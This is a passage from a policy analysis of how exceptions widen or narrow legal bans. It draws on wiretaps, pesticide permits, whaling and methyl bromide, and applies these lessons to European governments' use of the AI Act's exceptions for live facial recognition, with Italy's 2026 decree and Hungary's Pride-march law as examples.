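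The ban on real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) clearly meets only one of the six conditions, and it resembles the failed attempt more than the successful bans. It probably passed because of its exceptions, which let police keep the uses that governments valued most. Parliament's version without exceptions failed. The six conditions may therefore be a better guide to how complete a ban can be than to whether legislators can pass one.

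The table also leaves out two important differences between weapons treaties and the AI Act, the first of which is the voting rule. A single government can block an agreement in the CCW, but under the Council's rules it takes at least four to block an EU law. The consensus rule did not prevent the laser ban or the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it probably matters most when a powerful country objects strongly.

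The other difference is that bans on weapons can be reciprocal. An army that gives up gas can expect its enemies to do the same, and can threaten to retaliate if they don't. Police who give up facial recognition get nothing comparable from criminals, as the Council's chair pointed out in 2021. But police have to obey national courts, which can enforce a ban on them more easily than anyone can enforce a treaty on a major military power.

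Six cases can't show which of the conditions cause a ban to succeed. Even if each condition could only be present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table contains six. The conditions also tend to occur together, because a tool with good substitutes is usually worth less to its users, and a breach is easier to detect if the line is clear. Anyone who scores the cases already knows how they ended, and so may be inclined to find a clear line wherever a ban succeeded. The table also omits proposals that no government took up, which may have met several of the conditions.

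Changes within a single case are better evidence, because more of the other factors stay the same. Nearly all governments opposed cloning people, but the UN talks on cloning failed when some insisted on a wider ban. Five countries left the landmine treaty when they felt more threatened by Russia. These cases make it likely that the breadth of a ban and the value of the banned tool both matter, but they can't show how much each contributed to the ban on real-time remote biometric identification.

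## How exceptions widened or narrowed under other bans

Legislators can make a ban acceptable by allowing exceptions, but the exceptions may then grow until little of the ban is left. This can happen in at least five ways:

- Legislators add to the list of permitted uses.
- Officials turn an emergency power into a routine one.
- Users switch to a similar technique that the ban does not cover.
- An exempt agency or a private body does the forbidden work.
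- Nobody punishes breaches.

Only some of these changes are "function creep", though people often use the term for all of them. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system. The change looks like more of the same but is a change in kind that deserves debate. The definition covers police quietly starting to use a camera network for a new purpose, but not a parliament voting openly to add a crime to a list, because opponents can see that proposal and argue against it. An essay published by the AI Now Institute objects that such definitions make creep sound exceptional, although taking on new functions is a core feature of these systems. The essay may be right about how often creep happens, but the distinction is still useful, because publicity can expose a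 hidden change while it does little against one that a majority openly wants.

One exception may also make the next more likely. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might support, materially raises the chance that others will take decision B, which you oppose. Being able to tell A from B doesn't prevent this, because later voters, judges and legislators may draw the line elsewhere. But an unpopular B would stay unpopular after A if people were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics and always preferred options closer to their favourite.

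To make a slippery-slope argument convincing, its proponent therefore has to explain how A changes the later decision about B. A may change people's attitudes, strengthen one side politically, or be one of many steps that each seem too small to fight. It may also make B easier to carry out. In Volokh's example, a gun register makes confiscation easier because officials know which homes to search. Cameras and software that police have already bought for permitted searches likewise make wider searches cheaper.

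### The growth of the US wiretap list

The US Wiretap Act of 1968 resembles the European rules for live facial recognition. It generally bans wiretapping but lets investigators apply to a judge for permission if they are investigating a listed offence and can show that they need a wiretap.

Earlier restrictions had failed partly because officials found ways around them. A 1934 law prohibited intercepting and divulging messages, but the Justice Department decided it could listen as long as it divulged nothing. Granick, Toomey and colleagues report in *Mission Creep and Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'* (2019) that the department's wiretaps rose from six in 1940 to 517 in 1944. Federal prosecutors could not use evidence from these wiretaps in court, so they used recordings made by state police until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1957.

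The 1968 list had 24 categories of offence, nearly all clearly related to national security or organised crime. Congress had amended it 31 times by 2018, and it now includes mail fraud, false statements in passport applications and the theft of medical products. The number of amendments somewhat overstates the list's growth, because some only corrected punctuation, according to the notes to the United States Code's *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*. Other changes listed in the notes added offences, such as forced labour in 2015 and further firearms offences in 2022.

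Judges approved 304 wiretaps in 1969, 2,208 in 2007 and 3,813 in 2017. The list of offences that could justify a wiretap did not limit the number of wiretaps, and its growth explains only part of this increase. In 2007, 1,792 of the orders were mainly for drug offences, which investigators were already using wiretaps to pursue in 1969, so the total would have risen several times over even if no offences had been added.

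The requirement to show necessity did not limit the number of wiretaps much either. One federal appeals court held that the government's burden was "not extraordinarily high", and several ruled that investigators need not exhaust other methods first. Granick and colleagues claim that the Wiretap Act legitimised wiretapping and failed to prevent the increase, but not that it caused the increase.

The Wiretap Act also gives newer technology weaker protection. Prosecutors can seek an order to intercept electronic messages, such as email, when investigating any federal felony, not only the listed crimes. The Act requires courts to exclude phone calls that police intercepted illegally, but not electronic messages. Police who break the rules seldom face penalties, because acting in good faith on a court order is a complete defence. Prosecutions seem to be limited to blatant abuse, such as forging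 orders to spy on a love interest.

But wiretapping has since declined. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 1,735 orders in 2025, 58% fewer than the 4,148 in 2015, although Congress had not cut the list back. Encryption may be one reason, since investigators encountered it in 525 wiretaps in 2025 and could not decipher the messages in 486. Cost may be another, as the average wiretap cost about $93,000. These figures don't prove why use fell, but they show that a longer list does not always lead to more surveillance.

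### Emergency permits for banned pesticides

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that can harm bees. The EU restricted three of them in 2013 and banned all outdoor use of those three in 2018. But Article 53 of its pesticide law lets a government authorise a product for up to 120 days in "special circumstances", if a danger "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means".

Sugar beet growers wanted neonicotinoids because aphids spread viruses that damage their crop. Manufacturers coat the seeds with the insecticide before planting, when nobody knows whether aphids will reach a particular field. According to *What is an emergency?* (Epstein, Chapron and Verheggen, 2022), Belgium justified its permits by calling severe outbreaks "a near certainty". About 99% of Belgian beet production used these insecticides. The EU's 1991 pesticide law required an "unforeseeable" danger for such permits, but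 the current article omits that word. The paper argues that the article's title, "Emergency situations in plant protection", still implies something unexpected. It also argues that a ban means little if common situations count as special circumstances.

*Banned pesticides still in use in the EU* (2023), by the campaign group PAN Europe, examined 24 hazardous substances and found 236 emergency authorisations for 14 of them between 2019 and 2022. Neonicotinoids accounted for 47.5% of these, or about 112. Pesticide and seed companies held 36% of the authorisations, and farmers' organisations held 33%. Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative outlet, found that Bayer had obtained six neonicotinoid authorisations in its own name.

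An outside review did not end the practice. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food and farming, examined 17 authorisations that 11 countries had granted for sugar beet in 2020 and 2021. EFSA's *Neonicotinoids* concludes that all 17 were justified, because farmers had no alternative or because pests might become resistant to the alternatives. This contradicts the legal argument less directly than it seems to, because EFSA assessed whether farmers had another way to control the pests, whereas Epstein and colleagues also asked whether a predictable pest is an emergency at all. If only the lack of alternatives matters, governments can renew an exception every year until somebody develops a better alternative.

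In February 2020 the Commission barred Romania and Lithuania from repeating certain authorisations that EFSA considered unjustified, according to Agence Europe's *Bee-killing neonicotinoids*.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set a firmer limit on 19 January 2023, when it ruled in *Pesticide Action Network Europe and Others v État belge* (case C-162/21) that governments may not use Article 53 to allow treated seeds that an EU regulation expressly prohibits. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, then revoked two French permits for sugar beet, according to its *Neonicotinoids*.

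Governments disagreed about how far the ruling went. The European Commission's *Informal Technical Meeting on emergency authorisations* (2023) records that several warned of severe consequences for growers of sugar beet, maize and sunflowers. Belgium (2023) stopped authorising seed treatment with five substances, even for seeds meant for export, but reserved the right to permit spraying on leaves. It also concluded that a government could still allow seeds treated with a substance the EU had not approved for any use, as long as no regulation expressly prohibited treating seeds with it.

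PAN Europe's *No more derogations for banned pesticides in Romania* says that every country except Romania stopped issuing authorisations after the ruling. Romania issued 12 more in 2023 and 2024, according to Romania Insider's *EC opens infringement procedure against Romania on permissive neonicotinoids regime* (2025). The Commission began legal action in October 2025, more than two and a half years after the ruling. A Romanian appeal court later revoked three of the authorisations, and the government has proposed changing EU law to exclude treated seeds.

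England's beet growers faced the same pest but were not subject to the EU court. The Wildlife Trusts' *UK government allows ‘emergency’ use of banned bee-harming pesticide* (2023) reports that, four days after the judgment, the British government allowed a neonicotinoid on sugar beet for the third year in a row. It did so again in 2024 and did not refuse until January 2025. The ruling therefore explains the sudden change in the EU better than any new way of controlling aphids would.

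### Whaling under scientific permits

The International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. But the 1946 whaling convention allows each government to issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The commission's scientists can comment on a permit but cannot refuse it. The convention also says that whales killed under these permits should be processed as far as practicable, so a research programme can sell the meat.

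Japan began a research hunt in the Antarctic in 1987 and killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. Australia, which later took Japan to the International Court of Justice, said Japan had killed only about 840 whales for research worldwide in the 31 years before the suspension. A second programme, started in 2005, aimed to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales each year.

On 31 March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits for this second programme were not for purposes of scientific research. The judges examined whether the programme's design, including the number of whales it killed, was reasonable for achieving its stated aims, and did not try to define science. Japan had given little thought to non-lethal methods and could not properly justify its sample sizes. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers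 from the programme.

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season, but then started a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. That was far below the old target of 850, but above the 251 it had killed in the last season before the judgment, when protesters disrupted the hunt. In October 2015 Japan withdrew its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life. It left the convention in 2019, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

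The court had rejected one use of the exception, but governments could still issue their own permits. A law that let police decide whether their own use of a technology was justified would have the same weakness, even if a court could occasionally overrule them.

### Facial recognition in New Orleans and Virginia

Several American cities and states restricted facial recognition around 2020. Virginia's legislature voted unanimously in 2021 to stop local and campus police from using it unless a state law authorised them. The legislature passed such a law the following year, and it took effect on 1 July 2022, one year after the restriction. It let police use approved software for a list of purposes, but not to track people live in public. The legislature made this change openly, so it was not function creep, but it shows that requiring legislation gives little protection once a majority wants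 the technology.

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, during a rise in violent crime, the city council voted to allow searches for suspects in serious cases, with safeguards and reports to the council. According to records obtained by Politico, police made 19 requests in roughly the first year, so the exception appeared to be staying small.

But in May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that another system, run by the private nonprofit Project NOLA, had been scanning faces with more than 200 cameras and sending alerts to police officers' phones since early 2023. The alerts helped officers make dozens of arrests. The city's rules did not allow this kind of general live surveillance, and the police had left the alerts out of their reports to the council. The police chief had suspended the alerts in April, after the newspaper began asking questions.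 Council members then proposed changing the rules to permit live use.

Police elsewhere turned to other agencies for searches. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force since their city's ban. San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for searches at least five times, though they said none had produced a match.

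Software companies also offer tools that fall outside the bans. Track, made by the American company Veritone, follows people through video by their build, hair, clothes and accessories instead of their faces. If a law prohibits only facial recognition, police can use such a tool for some of the same purposes.

These cases show that the official number of requests can be a poor measure of use. In New Orleans, a count of the 19 requests alone would have missed the much larger private system. The cases can't be used to estimate how often restrictions fail, because reporters look for breaches and rarely cover cities that obey their own bans.

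### How the exemptions for methyl bromide shrank

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil and stored food. It damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects that layer, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the treaty's members accepted as critical.

A strawberry grower who still wanted methyl bromide had to go through several steps:

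1. The grower applied to the national government and explained why the alternatives would not work.
2. The government decided which uses to nominate and how many tonnes to request for a particular year.
3. An international committee of technical experts reviewed the request and recommended an amount, which was often lower.
4. The treaty's members set the final amount at a joint meeting.

Applicants had to show that no technically and economically feasible alternative existed and that losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt the market. They also had to limit emissions, and somebody had to be researching substitutes. Governments then reported how much they had used and how much remained in stock.

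The United States received the largest exemptions. The treaty's members authorised these amounts for its critical uses:

| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 2011 | 2,055 |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 2012 | 1,023 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 2013 | 562 |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 2014 | 442 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 2015 | 377 |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 2016 | 235 |

The exempted amount fell every year, by almost 98% in total, and the United States requested no critical uses after 2016. At the start, though, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the exceptions had defeated the ban. In 2003 and 2004 the treaty limited American production and imports of methyl bromide to 30% of the 1991 level. The exemption for 2005, the first year of the ban, came to 37% of that level, although part of it came from stocks. Governments disagreed so strongly about the American request that they held a special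 meeting in March 2004.

The treaty has a separate exemption for treating traded goods against pests, known as quarantine and pre-shipment use. It has no cap and needs no approval by other countries. Worldwide use of methyl bromide under this exemption stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year while critical uses nearly disappeared. The contrast suggests that the review mattered, but the comparison is imperfect because exporters often have fewer alternatives than farmers, since the importing country may insist on methyl bromide.

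Reducing one exception can increase demand for another. For example, one of the chemicals that replaced methyl bromide in soil was 1,3-dichloropropene. The EU has never approved it, but it ranked third in PAN Europe's count of emergency authorisations.

### Which safeguards made the difference

The exceptions had several safeguards in common, but only the critical uses of methyl bromide declined steadily under their own procedure.

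| Exception | Time limit | Outside control | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretaps | 30 days per order, renewable | A judge approves each order | Use rose until 2015, then fell |
| Neonicotinoids | 120 days, often granted again | Occasional review, then a court ruling | Routine use until 2023, then mostly stopped |
| Scientific whaling | Permits renewed regularly | Scientists could only advise | Expanded, then partly cut back after a court ruling |
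| Facial recognition in New Orleans | None | Reports to the city council | Police bypassed the rules |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Usually one year | Other countries set the total in advance | Fell almost to zero |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine | None | No approval by other countries | Stayed roughly level |

Expiry dates alone did little to limit exceptions. Emergency pesticide permits lasted 120 days, but governments could issue new ones the next spring. In 2025 a judge in California extended one 30-day wiretap ten times, to 330 days in total. The annual limit on methyl bromide worked better because a government could not renew its own exemption.

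Exceptions grew even when figures on their use were published. American courts, for example, reported the rise in wiretaps year after year. But the figures gave opponents evidence. PAN Europe used the Commission's database to count pesticide permits, and the judges in the whaling case could compare Japan's targets with its catches. Figures help most when somebody has the power to act on them, and when they cover private partners as well as official requests.

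An outside reviewer seems to help keep exceptions narrow if it can refuse permission in advance and control the total number or amount allowed. EFSA reviewed the beet permits only after governments had granted them. Judges approve wiretaps in advance, but each judge considers one investigation and nobody is responsible for the overall number. The members of the Montreal Protocol decided how many tonnes each country could use. Farmers in some member countries had already switched to alternatives, which probably made those countries less willing to let foreign competitors continue. Authorisations under Article 5 of the AI Act resemble wiretap orders in that nobody sets a total for them.

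Nearly all these exceptions required justification, so the burden of proof can't by itself explain why some widened and others narrowed. But for methyl bromide, the research requirement made the next application harder to justify, because each new substitute weakened the claim that none existed. The work involved probably also discouraged some growers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* points out that a middle position may collapse if it is too burdensome to administer. Officials may relax the rules or users may give up the exception, depending on who bears the burden.

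Substitutes were probably the most important condition, since farmers could hardly have given up methyl bromide without other ways to protect their crops. But they did not determine the timing. The EU ended its critical uses after 2008, eight years before the United States did, although farmers in both places grew strawberries and had access to many of the same methods. Most plausibly, substitutes made a reduction possible and the annual review forced governments to make it. Where no good substitute exists, as beet growers claimed, an exception may last until a court or legislature ends it.

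### What would show that exceptions do not erode a ban

A small number of authorised uses is weak evidence that a ban is holding, as New Orleans shows. A decline is not enough either, because police may simply have lost interest in the technology, which may be part of what happened to wiretapping. Better evidence would come from situations in which somebody had a strong reason to widen the exception and failed:

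- A shocking crime leads to demands for a longer list of offences, but the list stays the same.
- The technology becomes cheaper and more accurate, but the number of authorised uses does not rise much, and judges refuse some requests.
- Independent auditors compare the system's logs with the authorisations and find no other searches, including by contractors and neighbouring forces.
- Searches with similar techniques, such as facial recognition on recorded footage, do not increase to make up for the restriction.
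- Police who break the rules lose their evidence, their access to the system or their jobs.

Such evidence would be stronger if researchers compared places with similar crime and technology but different rules. A ban with exceptions would have achieved little if use grew just as fast under it as under no ban, even if police followed every procedure. Much slower growth might mean the exceptions were working as intended, even if the number of authorisations rose. The comparison should also cover many years, since after only one year the methyl bromide exemption looked like a failure and the one in New Orleans looked modest.

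## How European governments are using the exceptions

Since the ban took effect on 2 February 2025, some governments have written laws to use its exceptions, and others have concentrated on searching recorded images. Italy did both in one decree, in force since 30 September 2026. The decree began as an attempt to give a legal basis to the kind of facial recognition the Interior Ministry had already been using at a football stadium.

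### The Olympic Stadium in Rome

From 2021 to 2025, cameras at the entrances of Rome's Olympic Stadium took seven photographs of each spectator whenever the ministry's system was running. Rijtano (2026) describes the system in *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome’s Olympic Stadium*, using inspection reports by Italy's data protection authority. It stored the photographs for seven days with the name, date of birth and seat number from each ticket. After a crime, an operator could upload a picture of the suspect, and the software returned the closest matches among all the spectators. For a crowd of 50,000, the system kept 350,000 photographs per match, nearly all of people who were not suspected of a crime.

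The authority had approved a facial recognition project at the stadium in 2016, but under older law and for a different set-up. An anonymous source quoted by Rijtano said that the 2016 system did not create biometric templates of everyone in advance, but that the later one may have. The inspection reports do not establish whether it did.

Inspectors first examined the new system in August 2024, three years after its installation. They returned on 27 January 2025 and found images of everyone who had attended two Lazio matches in the previous few days. On 20 March Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi told the Senate that the technology complied with privacy rules. On 28 May the authority wrote to his ministry that the cameras had operated "in the continued absence of an adequate legal basis" and asked it to suspend them, which the ministry did the next day.

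The authority relied on data protection law, although the AI Act's ban had applied for almost four months. Whether the ban covered the stadium's system depends on how quickly police searched the images. A public document from 2021 described the system as "real-time", but a representative of the stadium's operator told inspectors that the installed version was not. Even a search of stored photographs might count as live under the Commission's test if police ran it during the match, because a spectator who throws a flare in the first half is usually still there in the second.

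The ministry blocked the release of figures on how many times it had used the software to identify someone, arguing that disclosure could harm public order and security. Without those figures, nobody outside the ministry can judge what the system achieved. The authority's investigation into possible violations was still open in September 2026.

### How Italy's decree changed

The Italian government gave its draft decree a first reading on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament two weeks later as Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026). The draft would have let systems automatically convert the faces of everyone at certain sports matches, concerts and demonstrations into biometric data and keep the data for seven days. Police would have had a searchable register of the whole crowd before anyone had committed a crime. In *AI Act all'italiana*, Padella (2026) warned that the draft's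 exceptions, ambiguities and weak controls could make the European safeguards meaningless.

The data protection authority objected in its Opinion 531 of 14 July that processing everyone's face indiscriminately did not fit the AI Act's rules on recorded footage, which provide for targeted searches for suspects or convicted people. The Commission issued a public warning on 30 July. The decree had also caused tension within the governing coalition, and ministers approved it on 4 August with changes that followed the EU's intervention, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026).

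The main change was that police software may convert pictures of faces into biometric templates only after a crime. Cameras at sensitive places and events still photograph people's faces. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a summary of the decree as published, reports that police can link the images to identity details from tickets and that the system automatically deletes the images after seven days. noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), an IT company's analysis from August, adds that police may keep images longer if an investigation is open.

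This is an improvement for most spectators. If no crime occurs, no template of their face should exist, and a thief who copied the archive would get photographs instead of ready-made biometric data. But software can make templates from stored photographs at any time, so only a legal condition and the system's controls now keep the archive from becoming a searchable register. The cameras also still collect pictures of everyone. The revised scheme looks much like the stadium system, at least if that system made its templates only after a crime.

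The lawyer Francesco Paolo Micozzi, whom Rijtano interviewed, fears that police could apply the same logic to LGBT events, religious gatherings and union meetings, where identifying participants may reveal their beliefs or sexual orientation. Deletion after seven days limits how long police can search a crowd, but it does little to help people who stay away because of the cameras.

For live identification, the government kept closer to the AI Act. The decree covers these uses:

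| Purpose | Who decides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a specific, serious threat; finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation | Public prosecutor | 15 days, with a 15-day extension; a defined area and named targets |
| Finding people suspected of certain listed offences, and fugitives in some cases | Judge for preliminary investigations | Sufficient evidence against a suspect |

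The time limits and the division between prosecutor and judge come from accounts of the text approved in August. Fifteen days is a long time for a search that should be strictly necessary, but the prosecutor may approve less and must tie the permission to a particular event or to the period strictly needed. Police may compare faces only with a database built for that search. They must delete it when the authorisation expires, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026).

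### Does a prosecutor or a judge decide?

Italian media gave different answers to this question. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* reported that the decision rests with the public prosecutor, while il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) described a "double check" by prosecutor and judge. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said control would be divided between the two but did not explain how.

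The accounts are compatible if the office that approves a search depends on the search's purpose. Il Sole 24 Ore was describing Article 8 of the decree, which covers prevention and searches for missing people and victims. For criminal investigations, noze says the judge for preliminary investigations decides, under a separate procedure in a new Article 359-ter of the code of criminal procedure. On this reading, each search needs approval from only one office. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), which summarises the published decree, refers only to "the judicial authority", a term that covers both offices in Italy.

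It is less clear whether a prosecutor's approval satisfies the AI Act, which requires authorisation from a judicial authority or an independent administrative one. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and already authorise wiretaps intended to prevent crimes. But Il Post notes that in other parts of criminal procedure a judge approves such measures, because the prosecutor represents one side of the case. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a prosecutor who directs an investigation cannot approve police access to phone records, and Italy then gave judges the power to approve it.

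The objection is weakest when police are looking for a missing child, since there may be nobody to prosecute. It is stronger when they are trying to stop an attack, because the same office may later prosecute the person they find. An Italian court could ask the Court of Justice to settle the question, but somebody would first have to challenge a search.

In urgent cases police may start a search after telling the prosecutor, even by phone, and must request authorisation within 24 hours. The prosecutor then has another 24 hours to decide, Il Post reported in August. This improves on the AI Act, which sets no deadline for this decision.

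### Data held on "another legal basis"

If the prosecutor refuses, police must stop the search and delete the data and results. The text approved in August makes an exception for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". It does not list those bases and refers only to the 2018 decree on police use of personal data.

Some exception of this kind is reasonable, and the AI Act's preamble has a similar one. If a station's ordinary security cameras recorded a robbery while police were running an unauthorised live search on the same video, the recording would have existed without the search. But the same reasoning could apply to all the video from those cameras. Police could lose their live results, keep the footage and search it later under the looser rules for recordings.

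The data protection authority had raised this problem in July, when it asked the government to limit the exception to conditions defined by law and warned of a "substantial weakening" of existing safeguards. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the dispute was one reason the decree's publication was delayed. The decree appeared in the Official Gazette on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160 of 2026. If the clause kept its August wording, its scope will depend on how prosecutors and courts interpret it.

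### The Italian government's case and the first weeks

The government presents the decree as a set of limits. Its press release describes live identification as a measure for "exceptional cases", and Sisto said that nothing would be left automatically to AI. The decree forbids police to build biometric databases by collecting images in bulk from the internet. According to noze, it also forbids them to add material they collect later to the existing databases they use to search recordings.

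Pasquale Stanzione, the head of the data protection authority, objects to indiscriminate surveillance but accepts that facial recognition can help investigators if they use it sparingly and with safeguards. Both sides therefore accept its use in the rare search for a kidnapped child. They mainly disagree about photographing whole crowds, which the ban's exceptions do not cover.

McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy deployed the technology on 1 October, the day after the decree took effect. There are no known public figures on how many searches prosecutors or judges have authorised since then, how many people the software has identified or how many arrests followed. Even with such figures, two months would be too short to show whether use will stay exceptional.

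### Hungary's law on Pride marches

Hungary extended facial recognition to an offence far less serious than any on the AI Act's list. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that breach a 2021 law against showing or promoting homosexuality to minors. The government justified the ban as child protection. People who attended a banned assembly could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to identify them. The same legislative package made the technology available for all minor offences.

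In the Hungarian system, police submit a picture to a state forensic institute, which compares it with a database that includes photographs from identity documents. Civil rights groups complained to the Commission that using this system against marchers would break the AI Act. Whether it would break the ban depends mainly on when police search the database. If they did so during the march, they would probably be using live identification for a purpose outside the exceptions. If they did so a week later, that would be post RBI, which Article 5 does not prohibit.

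The delayed search would be easier to defend under the AI Act, but it could still fail the strict necessity test in police data protection law, as in the Commission's example of the protest organiser. From December 2027, the AI Act's limits on untargeted searches of recordings may also rule it out, because attending a march is only a minor offence in Hungary.

On 28 June 2025 a very large crowd marched through Budapest with the mayor's support, despite a police ban. The following month, police announced that they would not fine participants. That decision avoided a direct test of the system, but people had to decide whether to march before they knew they would not be fined. A count of searches or fines would miss anyone who stayed at home.

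### Other countries

The German state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024 to allow live facial recognition, and in July 2025 police began using it in the district around Frankfurt's main station. The permitted purposes broadly follow the AI Act and include preventing terrorist attacks and finding missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking. The Hessian government argues that cameras can find such people faster than officers can.

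Germany's federal coalition, which took office in May 2025, planned to let security agencies compare suspects' faces with publicly accessible images online. This would extend searches of recorded material, not live identification. The plan was also a clear change from the 2021 coalition's promise to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces.

The AI Act appears to have stopped one existing system. Czech police had used facial recognition at Prague airport since 2018 and switched it off in August 2025. The digital rights group IuRe, which had campaigned against the cameras, credited the AI Act, because the country had no law authorising live use. If IuRe is right, the airport is a better example of the ban changing conduct than the stadium in Rome, where the authority relied on older law. But the ban had already applied for six months when police switched the system off, so they may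 have been breaking it during that time.

France has moved more slowly at home than its position in Brussels might suggest. Its law for the 2024 Paris Olympics allowed software to scan live video for events such as sudden crowd movements, but excluded facial recognition. In 2025 the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, called for a legal framework for facial recognition. Sweden's government has also pursued a law on its live use, mainly to address gang violence.

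None of these cases openly relies on the national security exclusion. That is only weak evidence that governments are not using it, because the AI Act does not require intelligence services to register or report on their systems.

### Who enforces the ban?

By 2 August 2025, member states had to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and many missed the deadline. In Italy, the national cybersecurity agency handles general market supervision, but noze lists the data protection authority as responsible for high-risk systems in law enforcement. That authority has shown that it can stop a police system, but it took until 2024 to inspect a system that the ministry had been using since 2021.

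Under Italy's decree, people who fail to adopt required security or human oversight measures for a high-risk AI system can also go to prison for one to five years, according to NT+ Diritto, but only if the failure endangers somebody's life or safety. An illegal scan of a crowd would seldom do that, so the offence gives little protection to people whom police scan illegally.

The Commission's most visible success came in Italy, before the government had adopted its law. The Commission's warning and the Italian authority's opinion arrived within about two weeks of each other, so it is hard to separate their effects, but the opinion had already identified the provision that the government later changed. In Hungary, the law was already in force when campaigners asked the Commission to act. The Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice, but such a case can last for years, so a ruling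 may come long after the marches affected by the law.

McConvey reports that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights is monitoring privacy and surveillance concerns as live facial recognition spreads. The agency advises governments and EU institutions but cannot order police to switch off their cameras. Its work may still be useful, because the annual reports required by Article 5 don't have to include how many faces the cameras scanned or how often police searched recordings instead.
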